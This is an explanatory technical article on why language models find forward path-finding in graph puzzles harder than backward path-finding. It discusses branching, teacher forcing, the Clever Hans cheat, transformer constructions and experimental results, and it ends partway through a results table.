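# Forward and Backward Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models: Why the Direction of a Chain Changes Its Difficulty

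## What it means to reverse a chain of reasoning

A chain of reasoning connects a starting point to a goal through a series of steps. A reasoner can work forward from the starting point or backward from the goal, and the steps are the same either way. However, a language model may write a chain easily in one direction and fail in the other. Researchers study this effect mainly on small graph puzzles, where they can check every step.

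### One tree, two paths

Most of the examples in this reference use the following tree.

```
        1
      /   \
     2     3
    / \   / \
   4   5 6   7
```

Node 1 is the root. Every other node has exactly one parent, the node directly above it, while a parent may have several children. The goal is node 5, and the task is to give the path that joins it to the root. The puzzle comes from *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024). A model receives the edges as a list in shuffled order, with the parent first in each pair, and then the root and the goal:

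2→5, 1→3, 3→6, 1→2, 3→7, 2→4; root 1; goal 5

The *backward path* runs from the goal to the root (5, 2, 1), and the *forward path* is the same path in reverse (1, 2, 5).

Each backward move is a *local step*, meaning that the current node and a single edge determine it. The only edge in the list that ends in 5 is 2→5, so the next node is 2. Only one edge ends in 2, so the next node is 1. In the forward direction, two edges leave node 1, and neither includes the goal. Choosing 2 over 3 therefore takes *lookahead*, meaning that the model has to work out a later part of the path to pick the current step.

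In a tree this small, little lookahead is needed because node 2 is directly above the goal. The lookahead grows with the length of the path. If the path has m edges, a model that works up from the goal needs m − 1 parent lookups to find the first node after the root. For a path of ten edges, it needs nine lookups before it writes anything beyond the root.

### How a language model writes and learns

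A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments of this kind, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In the tree puzzle, each node number can count as one token. The model uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. An *autoregressive* model chooses a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. It does not go back to change a token.

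Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose central operation, attention, works as a lookup over earlier tokens. For the position at hand, the network computes a score for each position it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information stored there. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, construct a small transformer that finds a parent in this way. Each edge takes up one position, which stores the parent and the child separately, and the network compares the current node with the child in every position. The tree above gives eight positions, six for the edges and two for the root and the goal. When the current node is 5, the edge 2→5 receives a score α and the other seven positions receive 0, so the weight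 on the right edge is

e^α / (e^α + 7)

At α = 10 this is about 0.9997. The network retrieves the parent, 2, and repeats the lookup from there. To go down from node 1, the same operation would compare node 1 with the parent in every position. It would match 1→2 and 1→3 equally well and return an equal mix of nodes 2 and 3.

The standard training objective, *next-token prediction*, rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The same term often refers to how a model writes, and Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that researchers should distinguish the two. During training, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own output, a procedure known as *teacher forcing*. On the forward path 1, 2, 5, the model learns to predict 5 from the puzzle and the correct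 tokens 1 and 2, even if it would have written 3 instead of 2.

When the model writes on its own, nobody corrects the 3, and all later tokens build on it. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is over 86 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan regard this familiar complaint about accumulating errors as incomplete, because it assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor, which fails only when it generates text. They are concerned that for some tasks training never produces an accurate predictor.

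A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Each token the model writes becomes input for its next prediction, so the model can use the chain as scratch paper. It could solve the tree puzzle by writing 5, 2, 1 and then copying the nodes in reverse order. This is the *two-stage solution*, and it is what Yang and colleagues mean by "forward reasoning". In this reference, a model writes forward only if it produces 1, 2, 5 directly, without first writing the backward path. The distinction matters because the two-stage solution replaces the choice at node 1 with two local steps and some copying.

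### The path-star graph

A tree can have a junction at every level. Bachmann and Nagarajan reduced the puzzle to a single junction with the *path-star graph*, in which several separate arms leave one start node and the goal lies at the end of one arm. Here is an example with start node S, goal D and three arms:

S→A→B, S→C→D, S→E→F

The forward path is S, C, D and the backward path is D, C, S. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, use the same graph under the name "Star-Path" and turn it into a plain string with no separators. In that format the example could read

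C D S E A B E F S C S A S D S C D

The first twelve tokens are the six shuffled edges, the next two are the start and the goal, and the last three are the forward path. The labels and the order of the edges change randomly between problems, so a model cannot rely on memorised paths.

The graph is useful because it puts all the difficulty of the forward path into one token. After C, the model can complete the arm by following edges. A model that has learned only to follow edges will pick the right arm one time in three. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that teacher-forced models stay at about this guessing rate on the forward path, although they can learn the backward one.

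### Why the order should not matter

Probability theory gives no hint of such an asymmetry. By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is a product of conditional probabilities, and the product can start from either end. For three tokens a, b and c:

P(a, b, c) = P(a) · P(b | a) · P(c | a, b)

P(a, b, c) = P(c) · P(b | c) · P(a | b, c)

Each conditional probability is a ratio of joint probabilities. For instance, P(b | a) is P(a, b) / P(a). When the ratios are multiplied, everything cancels except P(a, b, c). Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the proof for any fixed order of any number of tokens in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*. The rule still holds when every term is also conditional on a puzzle that the model has already read. A perfect predictor therefore gives the forward path the same total probability whichever end it is written from.

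Writing one token at a time also doesn't rule anything out in principle. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that every distribution over sequences can be represented by some next-token predictor.

Equal totals can still hide very different steps. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, give the example of the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, in the form 3 × 4 = 12. In reading order, the 3 has probability 1/9 and so does the 4, after which both digits of the result are certain. From the other end, 12 of the 81 products end in 2. Four of those 12 have the result 12, one of those four has 4 as its second factor, and the 3 is then certain. Both orders come to 1/81:

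1/9 × 1/9 × 1 × 1 = 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4 × 1

In reading order, all the uncertainty is in two tokens and the model has to multiply, while in the opposite order the uncertainty is spread over three tokens and the task is closer to factoring.

In the tree puzzle, the edges, the root and the goal determine a single correct path, so a perfect predictor gives every token in that path a probability of 1 in both directions. The two directions can still need different amounts of computation per token. One lookup finds the next node of the backward path, while a single token of the forward path may need many lookups.

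Training can also make one direction harder than the other, because the chain rule guarantees that a perfect predictor exists but not that training will find it. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) note that real networks only approximate each conditional probability, and ask whether some orders lead to smaller errors than others. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that every order is valid but some are easier to predict than others. So if one direction is harder, the reason must be how the probability is spread over the steps, how much computation each step needs, or which predictor training finds.

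### Three things that "backward" can mean

Papers on this subject use "forward" and "backward" for different operations, and results about one of them do not automatically carry over to another.

This report is mainly about reversing the **order of reasoning steps**. The model reads the same puzzle, given as an edge list, but writes the answer as 5, 2, 1 instead of 1, 2, 5.

A chain of reasoning can be reversed by reversing the order of all the tokens in the text, including those that state the puzzle. A model trained on tree puzzles in this form would have to write the path before seeing any of the edges. Papadopoulos and colleagues use "backward" in this sense, for a model that predicts the previous token instead of the next one, and *LEDOM* (2025) describes a language model that works the same way.

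The first two senses are easy to confuse in arithmetic. Reversing the tokens of 3 × 4 = 12 gives 2 1 = 4 × 3, while reversing its logical order gives 12 = 3 × 4. Luo et al. criticise Papadopoulos et al. and Zhang et al. for treating a logical reversal as a token reversal. The objection is weaker when each number's digit count is fixed, because 12 = 3 × 4 is then another fixed reordering of the same tokens, which Luo et al.'s own proof covers.

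A fact that a model has memorised can have a direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". One of its invented facts, reproduced in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), is that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". After training on sentences in that order, a model given only the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

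For graph puzzles, this third sense matters when the model has memorised the edges during training (*in-weights*) instead of being given them in the prompt (*in-context*). Learning that 2 is a child of 1 may not help the model name the parent of 2. When the prompt lists the edges, attention can compare the current node with either end of an edge. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) compares the two settings on path-star graphs.

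### Four explanations

The choice of direction is much older than language models. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two approaches from classical AI. *Forward chaining* starts from known facts and rules and adds conclusions until it reaches the goal, while *backward chaining* starts from the goal and breaks it into sub-goals until the facts settle them. Programs that searched for proofs mostly worked backward. The usual advice, repeated in section *3.8 Search Refinements* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, is to search in whichever direction has fewer branches.

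That advice underlies the branching explanation. A node can have many children but only one parent, so finding the path forward requires a search, while tracing it backward requires only a series of lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan instead blame the training signal. They argue that teacher forcing lets a model predict most of the forward path by following edges, which leaves too little information for it to learn which branch to take at the junction. Trainin and colleagues point to the fixed order of writing, which makes an autoregressive model choose a branch when it reaches the junction. A *discrete diffusion model*, which fills in masked tokens over several rounds, can start from the goal.

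The fourth explanation is that text itself has a direction. Papadopoulos and colleagues support it with evidence that models predicting text in reading order have a small but consistent advantage. This explanation also allows for backward reasoning to be harder than forward reasoning. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reports that language models plan worse from the goal than from the start, and suggests that left-to-right writing and biases in the training data may be responsible.

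## First view: branching makes one direction a search and the other a series of lookups

The branching explanation attributes the asymmetry to the problem itself. If branching is the whole explanation, one direction should be harder for any reasoner, including one that does not write from left to right.

### Counting the choices

In the example tree, each backward step has one candidate, while nodes 1 and 2 on the forward path have two each. Four paths lead from the root to a leaf, and one of them ends at 5.

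Choosing a forward step is difficult partly because there are several candidates, and partly because the right one depends on edges further down the tree. If the goal changes from 5 to 6 while the tree stays the same, the correct first move changes from 2 to 3, and the edges that determine this, 2→5 and 3→6, are one level further down. A backward step does not depend on distant edges, because the parent of 5 is 2 whatever the rest of the tree looks like.

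More generally, suppose every node above the bottom level has b children and the leaves are m edges below the root. The tree then has b^m paths from root to leaf, so a model that guesses at each junction on the way down reaches the goal with probability 1/b^m. The backward path takes m lookups for any b. With b = 2 and m = 10, guessing succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, while the backward path takes ten lookups.

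A systematic search is more reliable than guessing but may cover much of the tree. *Depth-first search* follows one branch to the bottom, backs up to the last junction that still has an untried child, and continues from there. If every leaf is equally likely to be the goal, the average number of nodes it enters is

m + 1 + ½ [(b − 1) + (b² − 1) + … + (b^m − 1)]

The search visits the m + 1 nodes on the correct path, plus the nodes in about half of the wrong branches, which it explores before taking the right one. For b = 2 and m = 10, it visits 1,029 of the tree's 2,047 nodes. The amount of searching grows more slowly in a path-star graph, which has a single junction. With k arms of m edges each, a search from the start follows at most km edges, and one from the goal follows m.

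These figures compare ways of searching, but a model can search in one direction and write in the other. To write 1, 2, 5, it can either search down from the root, which may cover half the tree, or first work up from the goal internally, which takes m − 1 lookups. It has to finish those lookups before it writes the first node after the root. Branching therefore does not make the forward path exponentially hard to write.

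Researchers in classical planning counted branches in the same way. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), they generally considered backward methods more effective because many actions are possible in a given state, while far fewer could have led to it. According to *More Sophisticated Search*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, backward search requires that the goals be known in advance and that the searcher be able to find the nodes that lead to a given node. The tree puzzle meets both requirements because the prompt names the goal and lists edges that a model can match from either end.

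### One small model, both directions

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) directly tested the effect of direction by training a small transformer, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on binary trees of 16 nodes and changing only the direction of the answer. The model reached 54 per cent exact-match accuracy after 50 passes through the training data when the path ran from root to leaf, and 99.7 per cent after two passes when it ran from leaf to root.

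Guessing can produce correct paths in these trees, so the 54 per cent does not mean that the model had half learned to look ahead. Some nodes have only one child, and a forward step from one of them involves no choice. In one example from the paper, the correct path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, where nodes 4 and 8 have two children each and nodes 2 and 5 have one. A model that guessed at the junctions would write this path correctly one time in four, and would do better on paths with fewer junctions.

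Maltoni and Ferrara's six-layer model reached 99.9 per cent on the forward path in about 50 passes. They agree with *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* that such a model works backward internally before it writes. The two-layer model has too few layers to do this on longer paths. These results fit the branching argument well, because the hard direction needs more depth and more training than the easy one.

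### When steps merge

Starting from the goal helps in a tree only because the edges merge on the way to the root. Reversing every arrow in the running tree gives the edges 5→2, 4→2, 2→1 and so on. With 5 as the starting point and 1 as the goal, the forward path is 5, 2, 1, and each step is a lookup. The backward path is 1, 2, 5, and it requires a choice at every node.

Calculations behave like this reversed tree whenever different inputs give the same result. Take the rule "square the number and keep the last digit". Starting from 7, it gives 9 (from 49) and then 1 (from 81), and each number determines the next. Going backward, the number before the final 1 could be 1 or 9, and the number before 9 could be 3 or 7. Even if the prompt states that the chain began with 7, a model that writes the chain from the end has to work forward internally, squaring 7, before it can choose between 1 and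 9.

People seem to adapt to this difference. Springer Nature Communities' *Why people predict backward or forward* describes six studies in which participants learned which emojis tended to lead to which others, then chose actions to reach a rewarded one. When possible futures outnumbered possible pasts, participants predicted backward from the goal. When the researchers reversed the layout so that paths converged, they switched to predicting forward. The participants were not writing text one token at a time, so at least some of the effect of branching does not depend on how language models work.

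Many problems are ordinary directed graphs rather than trees or reversed trees. A node can have several parents as well as several children, so a reasoner faces choices in both directions. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, object that most proofs about path-finding concern trees, where two nodes have at most one path between them and little search is necessary. A general graph can also contain loops and dead ends, so a searcher has to remember where it has been. Which direction requires less search therefore depends on the graph, and *Thinking Forward and Backward* notes that in some planning problems the search space is smaller from the goal.

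### A one-layer transformer for the backward path

Yang and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer can find paths in trees if it writes enough intermediate steps. They also proved that gradient descent, the standard method of gradually adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its error, leads to such a transformer.

Their model is simpler than an ordinary language model. It reads and writes whole edges and feeds its output back as a vector without converting it into a definite token.

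For the running tree, the input to the backward task has eight columns:

```
upper   2   1   3   1   3   2   –   5
lower   5   3   6   2   7   4   1   –
```

Each of the first six columns is an edge, with the parent above the child. The seventh column has the root in its lower row, and the eighth has the goal in its upper row. Dashes mark blanks. The current node is always the upper entry of the last column, and the attention head compares this node with the lower entry of every column.

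The comparison uses a matrix B, which the model learns. If x is the vector that represents the current node and y is the vector for a column's lower entry, the column's score is yᵀBx. Let A be the matrix that contains the vectors of all S possible node labels. Then AᵀBA is a table of scores for every pair of labels, and the construction sets it to

AᵀBA = αI

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A pair of identical labels scores α, and any other pair scores 0. A suitable B exists for every value of α as long as no label's vector is a combination of the others.

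When the current node is 5, only the column (2, 5) scores α. The model outputs this column and appends it to the input, so the upper entry, 2, becomes the current node. The model then outputs (1, 2), the only column with 2 in its lower row, and reaches the root in m = 2 steps.

The diagonal has to be large because the matching column shares the total weight with all the others. At α = 0, all columns receive equal weight and the output is an average of the whole input. At α = 10, the matching column receives almost all the weight in this small tree, but only about 0.957 if there are a thousand columns. The remaining weight mixes other edges into the output, and the model then uses this blurred vector for its next lookup. As α grows, the output approaches the correct path for every tree.

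The number of siblings hardly matters here. If node 2 had ten children instead of two, the input would have eight more columns, but 5 would still match only one column.

### Writing the path twice

For the forward task, Yang and colleagues use the two-stage solution, in which the model writes the backward path and then reverses it. This takes a second attention head and a third row of input, which holds a stage mark:

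```
upper   2    1    3    1    3    2    –    –
lower   5    3    6    2    7    4    1    5
mark   fwd  fwd  fwd  fwd  fwd  fwd  fwd  back
```

The last column, which holds the goal, is marked "back" and starts the backward stage. All the other columns are marked "fwd", although the model reads the edges during the backward stage. The mark on the edges distinguishes them from the columns the model will write.

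The current node is now the lower entry of the last column, and the current mark is the one below it. Head 1 selects a column and swaps its two entries before it outputs them. Head 2 selects only a mark. Both heads score every column by adding up three items:

| Feature of the column | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower entry matches the current node | +1 | +1 |
| Upper entry is blank | −1 | +1 |
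| Mark is the same as the current mark | −¼ | +¼ |
| Mark differs from the current mark | +¼ | −¼ |

The model multiplies these totals by a large number, so nearly all the weight goes to the column with the highest total, or to several columns if they tie. The theorem allows a range of values, and those in the table are close to the ones training reaches for the backward stage. For the forward stage, training makes the entries shown as ¼ at least that large.

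For goal 5, the model then goes through four steps:

| Step | Current node and mark | Head 1 selects | Head 2 selects | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, back | edge (2, 5), score 1.25 | goal column, 2.25 | (5, 2), back |
| 2 | 2, back | edge (1, 2), 1.25 | goal column and step 1's output, 1.25 each | (2, 1), back |
| 3 | 1, back | step 2's output, 0.75 | root column, 1.75 | (1, 2), fwd |
| 4 | 2, fwd | step 1's output, 1.25 | matching or blank columns marked fwd, 1.25 each | (2, 5), fwd |

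The mark switches from "back" to "fwd" at step 3, when the current node is 1, the root. The root has no parent, so no edge has 1 in its lower row, but the root column does, and its upper entry is blank. Head 2 gives the root column one point for the match and one for the blank, then subtracts a quarter because its mark differs from the current one. The total of 1.75 is higher than the 1.25 of the best columns marked "back", so the root column supplies the "fwd" mark. It could not have the highest score earlier because 1 was not yet the current node.

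At the same step, head 1 has to avoid the root column, which contains no second node. The penalty for a blank entry lowers the root column's score to 0.25. The column the model has just written, (2, 1), has the highest score, 0.75. Head 1 swaps its two entries to get (1, 2), the first edge of the forward path.

At step 4, three columns have 2 in the lower row: the original edge (1, 2), the column (5, 2) from step 1 and the column (1, 2) from step 3. Without stage marks, head 1 would give them equal weight. The current mark is now "fwd", so head 1 gives more weight to columns marked "back". It selects (5, 2), swaps the entries and outputs (2, 5).

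Node 2 has another child, node 4, but head 1 does not have to rule it out because it reads the path the model wrote in the backward stage, which does not include node 4. That path has only one way down from each node, so the second half of the task involves no branching.

The model writes 2m columns in total. Yang and colleagues set the number of steps for each tree in advance, so the model does not have to learn when to stop.

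### What gradient descent finds

A construction shows that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them. Yang and colleagues therefore analysed training that starts with every trainable parameter at zero. At that point, the backward model gives every column equal weight.

The training trees are perfect binary trees of depth m, so every node above the bottom has two children and all the leaves are m edges below the root. Each tree has N = 2^(m+1) − 1 nodes. Their labels are drawn at random from S possible labels, and the goal is a random leaf. Training uses teacher forcing, and the training error is the squared distance between the model's output and the correct next column. The analysis assumes that the label vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other.

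Let ε be the target for the training error and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The number of iterations that guarantees an error of at most ε is

backward task: O( (mS / ηε) · log(Nm / ε) )

forward task: O( (S / η) · (m / ε)^(3/2) · log(N / ε) )

where O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of". Apart from the logarithms, the iterations grow in proportion to 1/ε for the backward task and 1/ε^(3/2) for the forward task. To reduce the error to a hundredth of its value, the bounds allow 100 times as many iterations for the backward task and 1,000 times as many for the forward one. The forward theorem also requires a learning rate of order 1/(mN) or less, which adds further iterations.

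The 1/ε in the backward bound comes from the end of training. Early on, the diagonal entries of the score table grow while the other entries stay close to zero, until the correct edge receives half the weight on the first step. After that, the diagonal grows more and more slowly as the model nears the solution, because when the correct edge has weight 1 − δ, the remaining error and each update to the diagonal are both of order δ².

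The diagonal does not have to become very large. For a tree of depth 4, a value of about 6.8 brings the training error below 0.01 if the other entries are zero.

Training progresses less directly on the forward task. One of the parameters that make head 1 favour columns with a different mark initially moves in the wrong direction. Head 1 should prefer the original edges during the backward stage, but early in training its preference shifts away from them before later reversing.

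Yang and colleagues also proved that the trained models work on unseen trees. For the backward task, take a new tree with N′ nodes and a path of m′ edges. After enough training, the error on it is at most

4 · max{ 1, ((N′ + m′ − 1) / (N + m − 2))² } · (m′ / m) · ε

For example, a model trained on trees of depth 4 may be given a tree with 61 nodes and a path of six edges. The bound is then 24ε. Since training can make ε as small as desired, the error on the larger tree also goes to zero. The new tree can have any shape, but its labels must be among the S labels used in training, because the score table has a separate diagonal entry for each label and training has to raise every one.

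The experiments matched the theorems. Yang and colleagues trained the backward model on trees of depth 4 with 31 labels, and the forward model on trees of depth 3 with 25 labels. They tested on 1,024 random trees of various depths and sizes, with up to three children per node. Training and test errors fell towards zero, and the learned parameters moved as the analysis predicted, including the one that changes direction.

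A perfect binary tree of depth 4 has 31 nodes, so the backward model's test trees could differ in shape from the training trees but could not have more nodes. The two experiments also used different depths, numbers of labels and learning rates. Their error curves therefore cannot show which direction is easier to learn.

### How far the proof supports the branching argument

The two rates are upper bounds on the number of training iterations, so they don't prove that forward reasoning is harder to learn. Training may need far fewer iterations, and the larger exponent could reflect the method of proof. Proving that the forward task is harder would require a lower bound on its training time that exceeds the upper bound for the backward task, and Yang and colleagues give no lower bound for either.

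The forward task is also longer by design, because its correct answers contain the backward path and then the forward path, with a stage mark at each step. The training data therefore include examples of when to change direction. Yang and colleagues call the switch autonomous, which is accurate when the trained model runs on a new tree, but the model did not discover by itself that it should start from the goal. Neither task requires a model to write 1, 2, 5 without first writing the backward path.

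Yang and colleagues state that solving the forward task requires solving the backward task first. Their model does it that way, but there is another route. A model can write out a search from the root, including its mistakes. With goal 5 and an unlucky choice of branches, a depth-first search of the running tree would read

1, 3, 6, 3, 7, 3, 1, 2, 4, 2, 5

Every step is now easy. The model moves to an untried child, or back up if there is none, and its earlier output records which nodes it has tried. After reaching the goal, it can leave out the dead ends to get 1, 2, 5.

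Transformers can learn this procedure. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), three-layer models learned to continue written depth-first searches for every graph size tested. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer model can learn depth-first search on general directed graphs, given suitable training data.

After their two-stage proof, Yang, Huang and colleagues studied forward search in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the tree is hidden from the model. At each step the model receives only the current node and its type (internal node, wrong leaf or goal), then moves up or down. It cannot work back from the goal because it is not given the goal's location. It is rewarded only for reaching the goal. One attention head tracks which children the model has already tried, and another detects failure and triggers the move back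 up. After training on trees of depth 1 and 2, the model also succeeds on deeper trees.

Written forward search takes many steps. In a binary tree of depth 10, it takes 2,046 moves on average, including moves back up the tree, while the two-stage solution takes 20 steps. General graphs can require even more. According to *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), the best known method for a transformer of fixed depth that writes ordinary tokens needs on the order of n² steps to decide whether a route connects two nodes in a graph of n nodes. The same paper proves that a two-layer model can follow many branches at once if it feeds back vectors instead of tokens. It then needs no more steps than the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two nodes.

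The two-stage solution is one way to produce a forward path, and in a tree with many branches it is much shorter than forward search. The branching argument is right about how much work each direction takes, but a model can avoid hard choices in either direction if it is allowed to write down enough intermediate steps.

### Written steps in place of depth

The firmest conclusion from Yang and colleagues' work is that written steps can replace layers. A one-layer transformer performs one round of attention for each output, so if it writes 2m columns, it performs 2m rounds, and each can use the results of earlier ones. A model that writes the forward path directly has to fit the lookups for the first choice into its layers. Maltoni and Ferrara's six-layer model had enough layers to do this, but their two-layer model did not.

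A single layer is enough partly because Yang and colleagues place both ends of an edge in one column, while a normal prompt presents them as separate tokens. Ma and Sojoudi proved that separate tokens can require one layer to have a large representation even for a simple lookup, naming the child of a node that has only one outgoing edge. The representation size, which is the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision, must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges. In a dense graph of N nodes, that is on the order of N².

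A tree has only N − 1 edges, so its bound is much milder. Two layers also solve the problem in dense graphs. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, which brings the two ends of an edge together, and the second performs the lookup. Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model formed such circuits when it learned to write from leaf to root.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) presents a graph traversal problem that transformers provably cannot solve without a chain of thought, under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

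The practical effect can be large. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models on path-star graphs to write out the path back from the goal before answering. After only 20 training updates, the models solved problems that required 20 steps of lookahead. When the models had to name the first node of the correct arm without writing anything else, none managed more than eight steps.

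Written steps give the model more rounds of computation, and they give training a correct answer for every intermediate step. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this additional feedback. They point out that some models could carry out longer searches than they could learn from final answers alone. Models trained on five-step problems still performed above chance on problems of up to eight steps, but training directly on six, seven or eight steps never produced better results than guessing. Branching determines how many lookups the first choice requires, but it does not explain why training would fail to produce a model that can perform them.

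## Second view: teacher forcing removes the signal needed to plan

Critics of language models had long suspected that a system trained to predict the next token would plan badly. Bachmann and Nagarajan began the current debate in 2024 with a paper that made this suspicion a specific claim about teacher forcing. They argue that the easy tokens of the forward path remove the signal the model needs to learn the hard one.

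### The Clever Hans cheat

A path-star graph with longer arms shows the mechanism:

S→A→B→C→D

S→E→F→G→H

S→I→J→K→L

The goal is H. The prompt lists the twelve edges in shuffled order, followed by S and H, and the correct answer is S, E, F, G, H. Since the prompt names S, there are four nodes to predict. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct earlier nodes each time:

| Node to predict | Correct nodes the model receives | Easiest way to predict it |
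|---|---|---|
| E | S | Trace back from H through G and F |
| F | S, E | Follow the only edge that leaves E |
| G | S, E, F | Follow the only edge that leaves F |
| H | S, E, F, G | Follow the only edge that leaves G, or copy the goal |

A model that had traced the whole path back from H could predict all four nodes from the puzzle alone, but a single lookup gives the same answers for F, G and H. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its coach. The horse answered wrongly when the coach was absent. In the puzzle, the correct earlier nodes are the cues.

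Transformers learn this kind of lookup easily, using a small attention circuit called an *induction head* that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Tracing back from H to E takes three lookups in a row, so the model learns the cheat first.

Once it has developed, the later nodes stop influencing training. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, training raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. For F, G and H, p soon gets close to 1, so this amount falls to almost zero. All the remaining error is at E, where a model that has learned only which nodes come directly after S gives A, E and I a probability of 1/3 each.

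More data would not help, because the cheat gives the right answer in every training example. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish the cheat from the better-known shortcuts that language models learn, such as guessing the first digits of a product from the first digits of the factors. Those shortcuts connect the question to the answer and typically fail on unfamiliar problems, such as multiplying longer numbers. The Clever Hans cheat connects one part of the answer to the next, so it can fail even on the kind of puzzle the model trained on.

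### The indecipherable token

The model can now learn to work backward from the goal only by learning to predict E, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the *indecipherable token*. The training data contain the intermediate results G and F, but these come after E in the answer, and the model already has an easier way to predict them.

To see why E is hard to learn by itself, suppose the model builds its solution from simple operations of the form "find the current node in the edge list and copy the token j places before it", with j from 1 to 10. If the prompt puts each parent directly before its child, the correct choice is j = 1. The trace from H to E takes three lookups, so there are 10³ = 1,000 combinations, only one of which performs the trace.

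A combination with two correct operations and one wrong one ends up at an arbitrary place in the shuffled list, so it predicts E no better than a combination with three wrong operations. The error therefore doesn't show that the combination is nearly right. If training also checked G and F at the right moment, the model could find each operation separately and would have at most 30 options to try. A path of 20 nodes takes 18 lookups, so the model would have at most 180 options to try with such checks and 10¹⁸ without them.

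Bachmann and Nagarajan state the general version as Proposition 3. Let C be a set of candidate subroutines with discrete outputs, and suppose that a task requires composing l of them. Suppose also that changing any one subroutine completely changes each of the first k tokens of the answer. Learning the task from those k tokens alone then takes time

Ω(|C|^l)

which means at least a constant multiple of |C|^l. In the example, |C| = 10, l = 3 and k = 1.

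The proposition depends on several further assumptions:

- **No helpful bias.** A model may have seen similar problems with worked steps during earlier training. It may also tend to use the same operation at every step, which would reduce the 1,000 combinations to 10.
- **No memorising.** With enough examples, a model could store where the answer is located for every possible order of the edges.
- **A long enough path.** If the path is short, the number of combinations is small enough to search.
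- **No parallel solution.** The argument assumes that the model has to learn a sequence of separate steps. Repeated lookups can also be combined in parallel.

The first assumption is the most doubtful for path-star graphs, because the correct solution repeats one operation. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge these exceptions and say they have no formal proof. The proposition also treats learning as a search through separate programs, but gradient descent adjusts continuous parameters and might get some signal from a partly correct solution.

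In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a related task. The model starts from one of N items and applies 2k rearrangements in turn. Half are given in the prompt, and the model must learn the other half, which are fixed but hidden. The proof covers any method that learns only from averages over the data, measured with limited precision. Such methods are a common stand-in for gradient descent. If one trains only on full-length problems, it needs a running time or a number of examples of N^Ω(k), which is exponential in k. About Nk examples would contain enough information, so the difficulty is computational.

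Learning no longer requires exponential resources if the training data include easier problems. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in N and k when it trains on problems with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k rounds. In their experiment, a standard transformer learned four-round problems from such a mixture but not from four-round problems alone. The theorem does not apply directly to path-star graphs, because each hidden rearrangement is different and the model cannot reuse one operation.

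*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) also argues that next-token training on star graphs can turn into the parity problem, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Someone who knows all the digits except one can still only guess the answer. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, recent proofs that gradient descent struggles with parity extend to tasks that compose steps given in the prompt. It adds that most earlier hardness results concern only the worst case in a family of functions, so they do not show how hard one particular function is.

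In trees with a junction at every level, however, the correct earlier nodes do not reveal the next one. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a binary tree for this reason. Each node on the forward path takes one fewer lookup to find from the goal than the node before it, so a single answer contains both easy and hard examples. This may help explain why Maltoni and Ferrara's six-layer model could learn the forward path in trees with ordinary training.

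### Testing the explanation

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a separate model for each graph shape and tested it on new puzzles of the same shape, so unfamiliar sizes could not explain a failure. Each training set had 200,000 puzzles, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers. They used three models:

- GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch
- GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer already trained on ordinary text
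- Mamba, a 12-layer recurrent network without attention, trained from scratch

The results for GPT-2 Large, in per cent, were as follows. The number of nodes includes the start and the goal.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Guessing | Forward path | Follows a random arm | First node only | Backward path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 50.2 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 50.4 | 99.9 |
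| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 18.9 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 10.4 | 99.8 |
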